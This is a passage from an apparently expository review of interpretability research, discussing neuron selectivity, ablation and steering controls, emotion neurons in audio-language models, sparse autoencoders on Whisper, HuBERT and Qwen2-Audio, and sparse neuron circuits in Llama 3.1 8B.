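The same percentile cut selects equally many "music" units from the untrained network, but those units respond barely more strongly to music than to other sounds. This control therefore separates the effect of training from the effect of selecting units by percentile, and it could do the same for M2D. The result also shows that a network trained on a fixed list of classes can still become selective for a class outside that list, although music is a much broader category than a particular speaker or genre.

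Kim and colleagues tested what the music-selective units respond to by cutting music into short segments and rearranging them with smooth joins. This keeps the brief details of the sound but destroys longer patterns. Segments of 800 milliseconds left the units' response unchanged, while segments of 50 milliseconds reduced it from 0.768 to 0.599. The response of other units did not drop. Rearranging sounds other than music also weakened the music-selective units' response, so these units are sensitive to longer patterns in sound generally.

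The drop almost disappeared in networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Removing speech from the training data left a preference for music, with a ratio of 1.77, but made the units less sensitive to long patterns. Kim and colleagues infer that networks develop these units because the units help detect natural sounds in general.

The units are selective but far from monosemantic. A ratio of 2.07 means that other sounds produce nearly half the response that music does. On the 0-to-1 selectivity index, this is $(2.07 - 1)/(2.07 + 1) \approx 0.35$. Silencing the units also impaired the detection of sounds other than music, more than silencing units with middling or low music scores did, so the network uses its "music" units for other sounds as well. The paper is inconsistent about how many units were silenced, giving the number as 16 although 12.5% of 256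 is 32, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

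## Experiments that switch neurons off or amplify them

A neuron can be highly selective for a concept without the model using it to recognise that concept. For instance, a neuron that is active on angry voices might have no effect on whether the model calls a voice angry. Researchers test for such effects by changing activations while the model runs. Kawamura and colleagues did this with small groups of neurons in M2D, and Wu and colleagues did it with the neurons that *AND* had named. In audio, the most detailed experiments of this kind are about emotion in speech.

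### What ablation and steering add to correlation

Ablation sets the outputs of chosen neurons to zero. If the model then recognises fewer angry voices, those neurons contributed, at least indirectly, to recognising anger. Steering amplifies neurons, or learned directions such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the model then answers "angry" more often, amplifying them can push it towards that answer. A correlation between a neuron's activity and angry voices does not establish either effect.

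Both methods need controls. Removing thousands of neurons may damage a model regardless of what those neurons respond to, so researchers also remove an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, ideally from the same layers. They also need to measure the effect on other concepts. Suppose that removing "anger" neurons lowers accuracy on angry voices by 14 points. If accuracy on sad voices falls by 13, the neurons matter to the model but have little to do with anger in particular. The effect of a set of neurons on its own concept is called its self-effect, and the effect on other concepts is called its cross-effect.

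Setting a neuron to zero can itself disrupt a model. If a neuron normally stays near 5, zeroing it gives later layers a combination of inputs they may never have received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Researchers can instead substitute the neuron's average activation or its activation on a different input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all three methods in a text model. With every method, removing the neurons for a domain harmed performance in that domain more than removing neurons for other domains did. The drop was largest with activations from a different input, because these push the model toward a wrong answer.

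### Why a small effect is weak evidence

A model can lose an important part and still perform well if other parts make up for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They measured how much each layer directly adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, then replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

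The score often fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. Suppose a layer adds 3 to the score. If removing it causes a later layer to add an extra 1.5 and others to subtract 0.5 less than usual, the score falls by only 1, a third of what the layer was contributing.

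The model had learned to compensate for missing layers without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and could have taught it to do so. McGrath and colleagues tested whole layers, so their results don't show how often models compensate for the loss of single neurons. But *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), which ablates neurons, also reports that later layers can recover from disturbances in early ones.

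Redundancy can hide a neuron's role even if the rest of the model doesn't adjust when the neuron is removed, as may have happened with the French neuron in the largest Pythia model. A drop in performance is good evidence that a model uses a neuron, provided the controls are sound, but because of redundancy, the absence of a drop is poor evidence that it doesn't.

### Selective units in image classifiers and the sentiment neuron

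In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues tested whether classifiers depend most on the units that score highest on their selectivity index. They set units to zero and measured the effect on the overall loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, highly selective units were no more important than others.

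However, the overall loss can hide a unit's importance to a single class. Suppose removing one unit raises the loss by 1 on one class out of ten and has no effect on the others, while removing another unit raises it by 0.1 on every class. If the classes are equally common, both removals raise the overall loss by 0.1, although the first unit is far more important to its class. The results therefore show that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's general importance, but they don't show whether selective units matter to the classes they prefer. Testing that requires measuring the effect of removing a unit on its preferred class (the self-effect) separately from the effect on other classes (the cross-effect).

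Later studies disagree about whether selectivity is useful. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that ablated many units together and found that selectivity appeared beneficial, which suggests that redundancy had hidden its value in tests of single units. It also cites Ukita (2018), who found that removing orientation-selective units did more harm than removing less selective ones. Ablating a trained network can't show whether selective units were needed during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that they matter during the first passes through the training data.

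In text, the best-known case is the neuron for the sentiment of reviews, which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported in 2017. That it tracks sentiment doesn't establish how much the network relies on it. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) re-examined the neuron by ablation in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. Later work on a different model gives a reason to doubt that one neuron represents sentiment alone. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 small, several neurons with narrower roles write to one direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment. One seems to activate on words like "however" after something negative, and another on negative words that follow a contraction of "not".

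### Four ways to choose emotion neurons

In January 2026, Zhao and colleagues published the first neuron-level study of emotion in large audio-language models. In such models, an audio encoder converts a recording into vectors, and a language model (the decoder) takes these as input together with a written question. The researchers used the open models Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. For each speech clip, the model chose the speaker's emotion from five numbered options, which the researchers shuffled every time. The clips came from the IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast collections.

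As in Llama, a neuron's activation in these decoders is the product of two numbers. The researchers recorded only the gate, the number that comes from the nonlinearity, which differs slightly from the usual meaning of "neuron". Setting the gate to zero also sets the product to zero, so their ablations removed the whole neuron. But they chose neurons only by how often the gate was positive, ignoring its size and the other number.

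For each neuron, let $P^{(e)}$ be the fraction of token positions at which its gate is positive for clips with emotion $e$. The researchers compared four selectors, or rules for ranking neurons:

- Frequency ranks neurons by $P^{(e)}$ itself.
- Entropy prefers neurons whose activity is concentrated on few emotions, as AAPE did for classes of sound in M2D.
- Mean deviation ranks neurons by $|P^{(e)} - \bar{P}|$, where $\bar{P}$ is the neuron's average over all emotions.
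- Contrast margin takes a neuron's highest $P^{(e)}$ and subtracts its second highest. The neuron gets this score for its top emotion and zero for the others.

The selectors can disagree completely. The table gives the scores of four hypothetical neurons for anger:

| How often the gate is positive | Frequency | Entropy (lower is better) | Mean deviation | Contrast margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every emotion | 0.95 | 1.61 | 0 | 0 |
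| 2% for anger, 0.1% for each other emotion | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 60% for anger, 58% for sadness, 10% for the rest | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 60% for anger, 30% for each other emotion | 0.60 | 1.56 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Each selector ranks a different neuron first. Frequency picks one that is nearly always active, entropy picks one that is rarely active, and mean deviation picks one that responds to both anger and sadness. Only the contrast margin picks the neuron that is often active and responds clearly more to anger than to other emotions.

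For each emotion, the researchers selected the top 0.5% of neurons. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* that Qwen2.5-Omni's decoder has 28 × 18,944 = 530,432 MLP neurons, so each set contains about 2,652. Sets in Audio Flamingo 3 are the same size because its decoder comes from the same language model. A neuron can have a positive contrast margin for only one emotion, so the five sets together contain about 13,260 different neurons.

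### What happened when the neurons were off

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three collections. In each pair, the self-effect comes first and the average cross-effect second.

| Selector | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
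| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Mean deviation | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Contrast margin | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

With mean deviation or the contrast margin, accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points on the target emotion and changed by no more than 2 points on average for the others. Random sets of the same size had almost no effect, so the number of missing neurons can't explain the drop. The random neurons did not come from matching layers, but Zhao and colleagues report that matching the layers made little difference in pilot tests.

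The frequency selector shows why it matters to measure cross-effects, the changes in accuracy on emotions other than the one targeted. In Audio Flamingo 3, switching off the neurons this selector chose for an emotion cut accuracy on that emotion from about 54% to 19%, roughly the level expected from guessing among five options. Accuracy on the other emotions fell just as far, probably because the neurons most active for anger, for example, are mostly active for everything else too. Without the cross-effect measurement, this would look like the strongest result in the study.

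Entropy had no useful specific effect in two of the models and a moderate one in the third.

Switching off even the best sets did not remove the models' ability to recognise an emotion. With the contrast-margin sets off, the models still gave 71% to 79% as many correct answers as before. Either other neurons also carry information about the emotion, or later layers compensate. Larger sets had stronger self-effects but also did more damage to the recognition of other emotions.

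### Amplifying the same neurons

To steer the model, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the selected gates by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the two successful selectors, accuracy on the target emotion rose by 1.9 to 3.4 points, and accuracy on the others fell by less than one point. Steering random sets changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on average. Multiplying an inactive gate leaves it near zero, so this form of steering can only strengthen an existing response. That may be part of the reason the gains are much smaller than the losses from ablation.

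The researchers used each clip's correct label to decide which set to amplify, so the gains don't mean that steering makes the models better at recognising emotion. They also tried three methods that don't need the label: amplifying the set for the model's own first guess, weighting each set by its current activity, and amplifying every set at once. The best of these improved average accuracy by about one point in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, and none consistently helped Kimi-Audio. At $\alpha = 1$, amplifying every set lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on IEMOCAP from 64.6% to 60.7%. The researchers suggest that the sets may interfere with one another.

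### The emotion in the voice or the emotion in the answer

The researchers chose neurons using only clips that the model had classified correctly. This keeps the model's mistakes out of the statistics, but it also means that the model answered "anger" for every angry clip in the sample. A neuron that helps produce the answer "anger" would therefore look the same in these statistics as one that detects an angry voice.

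The ablation results fit both explanations, that the neurons detect anger in the voice or that they prepare the answer "anger". If a model becomes less likely to answer "anger", it will miss more angry clips but also mislabel fewer other clips as angry. That could account for the slightly positive cross-effects of the contrast-margin sets. Clips that the model gets wrong would help to distinguish the two explanations. When the model labels an angry voice as sad, a neuron that detects anger should still be active, while one that prepares the answer should not.

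The neurons' locations are consistent with both roles. On MSP-Podcast, they clustered in the decoder's first layer, in layers 6 to 8 and in layers 19 to 22 (counting from zero), with few in layers 15 to 18. Neurons in the first layer are unlikely to reflect a finished decision, but those in later layers could. The ablations removed neurons from all layers at once, so they don't show which group matters most.

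The neurons' link to emotion seems to hold beyond a single set of recordings. In Qwen2.5-Omni, switching off neurons chosen using one collection often reduced accuracy on the same emotion in another, though the effect was sometimes stronger in one direction than the other. The effect transferred least reliably for neutral speech. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may identify neutral speech partly by the absence of evidence for any other emotion.

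### Different sets can have similar effects

Two follow-up studies suggest that the exact choice of neurons matters less than one might expect. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, asked models to repeat neutral speech in an angry, happy, sad or surprised voice. They identified one set of neurons from attempts that an automatic emotion recogniser judged successful, and another from attempts that human listeners judged successful. The two sets shared only about 21% of their neurons. Yet amplifying either set in Qwen2.5-Omni made the target emotion more common, by 4.3 points for the recogniser's set and 3.2 for the listeners' set, compared with 0.5 for random neurons.

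The emotion neurons also affected what the model said. Amplifying the automatic set raised the word error rate, which measures departures from the original wording, from 19% to 30%, while amplifying random neurons raised it to 23%. At twice the strength, the rate exceeded 200%, which is possible because the measure counts added words. This is evidence that the neurons, at least as a set, are not used only for emotion. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, steering barely changed the emotion.

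Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, used the contrast margin to find emotion neurons separately in eight languages. Sets for the same emotion in two languages usually shared less than a fifth of their neurons, but many sets also worked in languages not used to select them. On French, German, Persian and Russian speech, removing Kimi-Audio's English sets reduced accuracy on the target emotion by 12.8 points more than removing the sets for other emotions did. For the Italian sets, the difference was 13.6 points. The study used only one collection of recordings per language, so the low overlap may partly reflect differences in recording conditions or acting style.

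These results would make sense if many more than 2,652 neurons carry some information about each emotion. Each ranking would then pick a different part of a large group, and removing any one part would weaken recognition without ending it.

### Neurons that respond to both sound and text

In October 2026, Lin and colleagues extended the search to animal sounds, speakers' gender and spoken language, as well as emotion. They looked for neurons that are unusually active both when a model's input is an angry voice and when it is a written sentence such as "The speaker feels angry". They define a neuron as the product of the two numbers, which matches the usual definition.

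They then switched off neurons for a whole task, such as those for all five emotions together, and increased the number until accuracy on that task dropped by more than a tenth and stayed down. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this took between 1,255 and 3,817 neurons, depending on the task. Accuracy on the other three tasks did not drop that far until at least 36,014 neurons were off. This test is broader than comparing one emotion with another because it also checks unrelated abilities.

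Ten of the twelve combinations of model and task showed such a gap, although resampling the test clips made the result for gender in Audio Flamingo 3 look unreliable. The two exceptions were both in DeSTA2.5-Audio, for animal sounds and spoken language. That model also receives a written transcript of any speech it detects, which could reveal the language without neurons that respond to audio. The transcript can't explain the result for animal sounds, because those clips almost never produce one.

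To steer the model, the researchers calculated the difference in the neurons' average activations between two kinds of text, such as descriptions of a happy speaker and descriptions of silence. They added a multiple of that difference to the neurons' activations while the model processed a recording. Unlike multiplication, this can activate an inactive neuron. Qwen2.5-Omni labeled 20% of silent recordings as happy without steering, and steering the chosen neurons could raise this to 100%. Steering the most effective of five random sets of neurons raised it to 45%, so a researcher who had not tried random neurons would have overestimated how much the choice of neurons mattered.

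The neurons respond to more than a particular word. When the researchers replaced "angry" with "furious" and made similar substitutions for the other emotions, they found largely the same neurons, and removing them had almost the same effect. The neurons may therefore represent an emotion in both sound and text, much as CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to both pictures and words. But a spoken or written description of anger could also prepare the model to answer "angry", so the experiment doesn't fully distinguish representing the emotion from preparing the answer.

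### From thousands of neurons to one

None of these studies of audio-language models tested neurons one at a time, so they don't show that any single neuron is monosemantic. A set of 2,652 anger neurons might include some that respond to loud speech, some to a raised pitch and others to hostile words. Removing them together would make a model worse at recognizing anger even if none of them responded to anger alone. The neurons are also in a language model that processes the output of an audio encoder, so the results provide little evidence about whether neurons inside the encoder stand for single sounds.

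*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes much smaller groups in text models, with seven to nine neurons each, for adding a plural "-s", choosing between "there is" and "there are", and copying from earlier text. It tests whether each group is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, then tests every subset of the group on prompts where the whole group passes. This is practical for nine neurons, which have 512 subsets, but not for 2,652. Before trying a similar search in an audio model, researchers would have to find out whether a much smaller group accounts for most of the effect.

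## Neurons compared with learned directions

If thousands of neurons each carry a little information about an emotion, a single neuron may be the wrong unit to study. The concept might instead correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. The superposition hypothesis predicts this for any layer that stores more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers usually search for such directions with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then test whether they respond to single concepts more selectively than neurons do.

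### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a model whose own training has finished. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a simple version. It takes the list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ at one position and does the following:

1. The encoder turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of feature activations, using a weight matrix $W_e$, two biases and a ReLU:

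$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

2. The decoder tries to rebuild the original list by adding up directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length 1, each multiplied by its feature's activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the total feature activation:

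$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The penalty is the sparsity rule, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. The toy network that stores three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, shows why an SAE needs this penalty. The directions sum to zero, so the SAE can raise all three feature activations by the same amount $c$ without changing the rebuilt list. If only the first feature is present, the activations $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1+c, c, c)$ rebuild the input equally well. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $\lambda(1+3c)$ for the second, so training favours the description with a single active feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues more generally that superposition only works if few features are active at once, so a search for sparse descriptions may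 recover the features that the network stored.

The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate feature values. For example, if a lone feature has a true value of 1, the loss is lowest at $1 - \lambda/2$. Many newer SAEs use a TopK rule instead of this penalty, which keeps the $K$ largest feature activations at each position and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some positions can have more active features than others.

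A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few learned directions. Its loss does not measure whether people can name those directions, so a low loss does not show that they match concepts.

### Features and neurons in a small language model

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on text. They then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion vectors of its neuron activations, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

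One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% at the feature's weakest activations and 98% at its strongest. The neuron whose activations follow the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. A search for neurons with any Arabic among their top 20 examples found only one neuron, with a single Arabic example. Anyone who studied this model neuron by neuron would probably have missed the concept.

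The researchers chose that feature because it was easy to check. To assess typical features, one of them rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from 11 evenly spaced intervals of activation, which avoids the bias of looking only at the examples that activate a unit most strongly. He based his ratings on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the unit's effect on the model's output. He rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

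| Measure | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median blind rating | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a language model at guessing which tokens a unit makes more likely | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in a second model | 0.72 | 0.46 |

A rating of 0 means the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. For the second measure, Anthropic's Claude used an explanation based on a unit's activations to judge which tokens the unit promotes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The SAE's training does not use the model's output, so this is a fairly independent check on whether the model uses the features.

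The third measure is somewhat biased towards the features. Each feature could match any of about 4,000 features in the second model, while each neuron had only 512 possible matches, and the best match tends to be closer by chance when there are more candidates.

The ratings are strong evidence that directions can be much easier to interpret than neurons, but weaker evidence about neurons in general. A layer of 512 neurons that has to handle English, Korean, computer code and DNA sequences has more concepts to represent than neurons, so the theory predicts that its neurons will each respond to many concepts. Larger models have more neurons, though they may also represent more concepts.

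### Features in Whisper and HuBERT

Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper and HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and everyday sound. Their detailed results come from Whisper small and HuBERT-base. Each SAE decomposes a layer's output in the residual stream, which has 768 coordinates, rather than the MLP neurons. It has 6,144 features, eight times the number of coordinates, and BatchTopK keeps an average of 50 active in each frame.

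If an SAE finds the model's own features, training it again from different random weights should find them again. Aparin and colleagues counted a feature as recurring if the frames on which it was active matched those of some feature in the second SAE, with an intersection over union above 0.5. They report that more than half of the features recur, but their published counts, which cover only HuBERT for this test, vary widely. As shares of all 6,144 features, they are:

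| HuBERT layer | Speech | Everyday sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

Only three of the 15 figures are above 50%. Some of the 6,144 features never activate and can't match anything, so the share among working features would be higher. Even so, a researcher who names a feature in an early layer can't assume that another SAE would contain it. Features also differ between models. In layer 12, only 180 of HuBERT's features had a match in Whisper on speech.

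The claim that erasing a concept takes 19% to 27% of the features comes from an experiment on one spoken vowel, the letter "A", in recordings of five people saying the alphabet. Aparin and colleagues ranked HuBERT's layer-12 features by how well each one separated "A" from the other vowels, then removed them in that order and retrained a classifier after each removal. After 1,152 features (19%) were gone, the classifier could barely recognise "A", but it still recognised the other vowels fairly well until more than 27% were gone. The two percentages therefore mark the range in which "A" was lost and the other vowels were not, and they don't show how many features must be removed to erase a typical concept.

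The number of features that must be removed also depends on the classifier. With regularisation, which discourages large weights, removing 160 to 400 was enough. The researchers warn that this range may be too low, because a regularised classifier can miss information that is still there. The classifier without regularisation is also limited, because there were more features than training recordings and it often failed to settle on a stable solution.

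The researchers also ran these experiments on HuBERT's original activations. With the regularised classifier, they had to remove more original coordinates than SAE features to erase a vowel. SAE features had little advantage for detecting one, though. When the researchers added units one at a time, starting with the most informative, one or two of either kind were enough to distinguish a vowel from the others with high accuracy. Other properties also took more features to erase than to detect. Between 10 and 150 features captured most of the information about a speaker's gender or about background noise, while removing a property completely took around 2,000.

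The features' link to phonemes is also harder to judge than it first seems. Aparin and colleagues gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames on which the feature was active, which is a test of precision. They then counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label, and got 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. If 50 features were active and each had a random label from a list of 39 phonemes, at least one would be right in

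$$1 - \left(\tfrac{38}{39}\right)^{50} \approx 73\%$$

of frames. The researchers counted only features above a threshold, so the level expected by chance may be lower, but the 92% doesn't mean that a typical phoneme feature is 92% reliable. A fairer comparison with the phoneme neurons in Whisper tiny would apply the same precision test to MLP neurons and SAE features from one layer.

### A monosemanticity score for Qwen2-Audio

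Faisal and colleagues report a much larger gap between features and original activations in Qwen2-Audio. In *AR&D*, they measure how alike a feature's most representative clips sound. For each feature they take the four clips that represent it best, $H$, and the four that represent it least, $L$. A second model, CLAP, turns every clip into a vector, so that clips with similar content have similar vectors. The score is

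$$m = \frac{E_H - E_L}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $E_H$ and $E_L$ are the average similarities between pairs of clips within each set, $\sigma$ measures how much those similarities vary, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the best clips have an average similarity of 0.9, the least representative ones 0.2, and the variation is 0.075, the score is about 9.33.

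That is the highest score that Faisal and colleagues found for any SAE feature, while the highest for an original activation was 1.14. These maximums don't show how a typical feature scores. The SAE also has several times as many features as there are original coordinates, which gives it more chances to produce an extreme score. And since the score depends on the top four clips out of about 118,000, a feature could score well while responding to unrelated sounds at lower activations.

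The figure for the original activations is suspiciously low, since the highest score was still 2.13 when the researchers replaced the representative clips of SAE features with random ones. One possible reason is that they rank clips by multiplying a feature's mean activation by the fraction of positions where it is positive. This makes sense for SAE features, which are zero most of the time, but residual-stream coordinates are often negative. A clip on which a coordinate is −5 throughout has no positive positions and scores 0. A clip with a mean of −1 and a third of its positions positive scores −0.33, so it ranks lower despite its much higher average activation. If the researchers also used this formula for the original coordinates, the "least representative" clips for those coordinates may have been almost arbitrary.

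The details of the 9.33 score are also unclear. One table gives 9.17, 9.31 and 9.33 as the scores for layers 5, 16 and 26. Another gives the same three numbers for layer 26 alone, using SAEs with 4, 8 and 16 times as many features as coordinates.

The expert ratings described earlier (4.29 for the names of SAE features, 2.13 for those of the original activations) are better evidence that the features are easier to name. Steering also worked better with the features. Raising those associated with happiness changed the model's answer from neutral to happy on 75% of clips, compared with 13% for the original coordinates. But the researchers chose what to steer by its name, and experts thought the coordinates' names were poor, so the researchers may have steered the wrong coordinates.

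All of these comparisons test SAE features against coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. They show that the features are easier to interpret than those coordinates, but there was little reason to expect the coordinates to be meaningful.

### Steering Whisper away from invented speech

Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences when the recording contains only noise. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting and preventing these hallucinations, one using the residual stream directly and the other using SAE features.

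A simple classifier predicted about equally well from Whisper's original activations and from its SAE features. On the full test set, its average AUROC for Whisper small was 0.76 with the original activations and 0.74 with the SAE features. For Whisper large-v3, the figures were 0.77 and 0.80.

The difference was larger for steering. With the original activations, the researchers added a multiple of the average difference in activations between recordings that did and didn't cause the problem. With the SAE, they changed only the most informative features, 25 in Whisper small and 10 in large-v3. The table gives the results for steering the last encoder layer.

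| Model and method | Noise clips that passed as speech | Word errors, clear English speech | Character errors, Chinese speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no steering | 72.6% | 3.5% | 22.0% |
| Small, original activations | 65.6% | 3.5% | 32.3% |
| Small, SAE features | 14.1% | 4.5% | 79.0% |
| Large-v3, no steering | 86.9% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Large-v3, original activations | 82.4% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Large-v3, SAE features | 29.0% | 2.4% | 42.9% |

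The SAE features gave far better control over noise, but made English transcripts slightly worse and Chinese transcripts much worse. Part of the damage to Chinese transcripts comes from the SAE itself. When the researchers replaced Whisper small's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and changed nothing else, the error rate on the same Chinese recordings rose from 22.0% to an average of 30.4% across layers. They suggest this happened because they trained the SAE without Chinese speech.

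The first column relies on two of Whisper's own confidence measures rather than on people reading the transcripts, so some of the improvement could come from changing those measures. The result shows that a few learned features can be more useful for control than one average direction. But neither method steers individual neurons, and a set of well-chosen MLP neurons might do just as well.

In 2025, Singh, Cherep and Maes used SAEs to look for interpretable concepts in models that generate music. Aparin and colleagues cite this study as the only work of this kind on audio before their own.

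### Doubts about the learned features

An SAE is trained separately from the model, so its features may reflect that training as well as the model. Critics have questioned how far to trust these features, and some of the problems they describe also appear in the studies above.

SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, as Paulo and Belrose argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) and as the HuBERT counts show in audio. The features also depend on how many the SAE has. In an SAE with 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, they found three: one preferred letters, one preferred digits, and one responded to encoded text. This is called feature splitting. A count of a model's concepts based on SAE features therefore depends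 on how many features the researcher chose, though the smaller set isn't wrong. Neurons don't have this problem because a trained model has a fixed set of them, although separately trained models have different neurons.

A feature can also unexpectedly fail to activate on some examples of its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *A is for Absorption*, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose a model represents "vowel" and "the vowel A" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present whenever someone says "A". An SAE with a feature for each would have a total activation of 2. It could instead learn one feature for "A" that points halfway between the two directions. That feature reconstructs the same activations with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which lowers the penalty. The "vowel" feature then does not activate on "A".

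The result is a feature that looks monosemantic but misses part of its concept. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in their Arabic feature, which failed to activate on several examples of a common prefix meaning "the". A different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Precision can't reveal these gaps because it is measured only where the feature is active. A researcher also has to check how often the feature is active when the concept is present.

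The most basic objection is that SAEs can produce convincing features from a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the features still scored well on interpretability. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control by shuffling the weights of their trained model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

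The two findings are compatible. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a feature that responds only to "file" can appear without learning. Such a feature is easy to explain, so it will score highly on an automatic test. A high score therefore shows that a feature responds to something recognisable in the data, but not that the model learned to compute it.

This matters for audio because a spectrogram already separates high sounds from low ones and loud moments from quiet ones. An SAE might well find features for "high-pitched beeping" even in an untrained audio network. Kim and colleagues used an untrained network as a control for music-selective units, but none of the three SAE studies of audio models described above reports a similar control.

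SAEs also leave part of the model unexplained, and studying their features will not reveal what that part does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model lost 21% of the benefit that the MLP layer provides. With 131,072 features, it lost 5.5%.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Researchers often use SAEs because they assume that a computation involves too many neurons to follow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour.

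The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Harder examples put other nouns in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four patterns to find a circuit, and 40 new pairs to test it. To find a circuit, they ranked every neuron by an estimate of its effect on the choice of verb:

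$$\text{attribution} = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and $v(x')$ is its activation on the sentence with the other subject. The last term estimates how much $m$, the model's preference for the correct verb, changes when the activation rises by one unit. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and each extra unit adds 0.4 to $m$, its attribution is $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$.

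The last term changes as the activation changes, so a common method, integrated gradients, averages it over a series of steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues also used RelP, which treats certain parts of the model as constants for a given sentence, including the attention pattern and the multiplier inside the nonlinearity. This makes the effects easier to trace and needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their experiments. They used the simplified model only to rank neurons and tested the circuits in the original model.

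The test replaces every neuron outside the circuit $C$ with its average activation and asks how much of the preference survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the preference in the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every neuron is at its average. If the full model has a preference of 4, the circuit alone gives 3.9, and averaging everything gives 0.5, faithfulness is $3.4/3.5 \approx 0.97$. The researchers also did the reverse, replacing the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit contains everything important, this should leave almost no preference, and the corresponding measure, completeness, should be close to 0.

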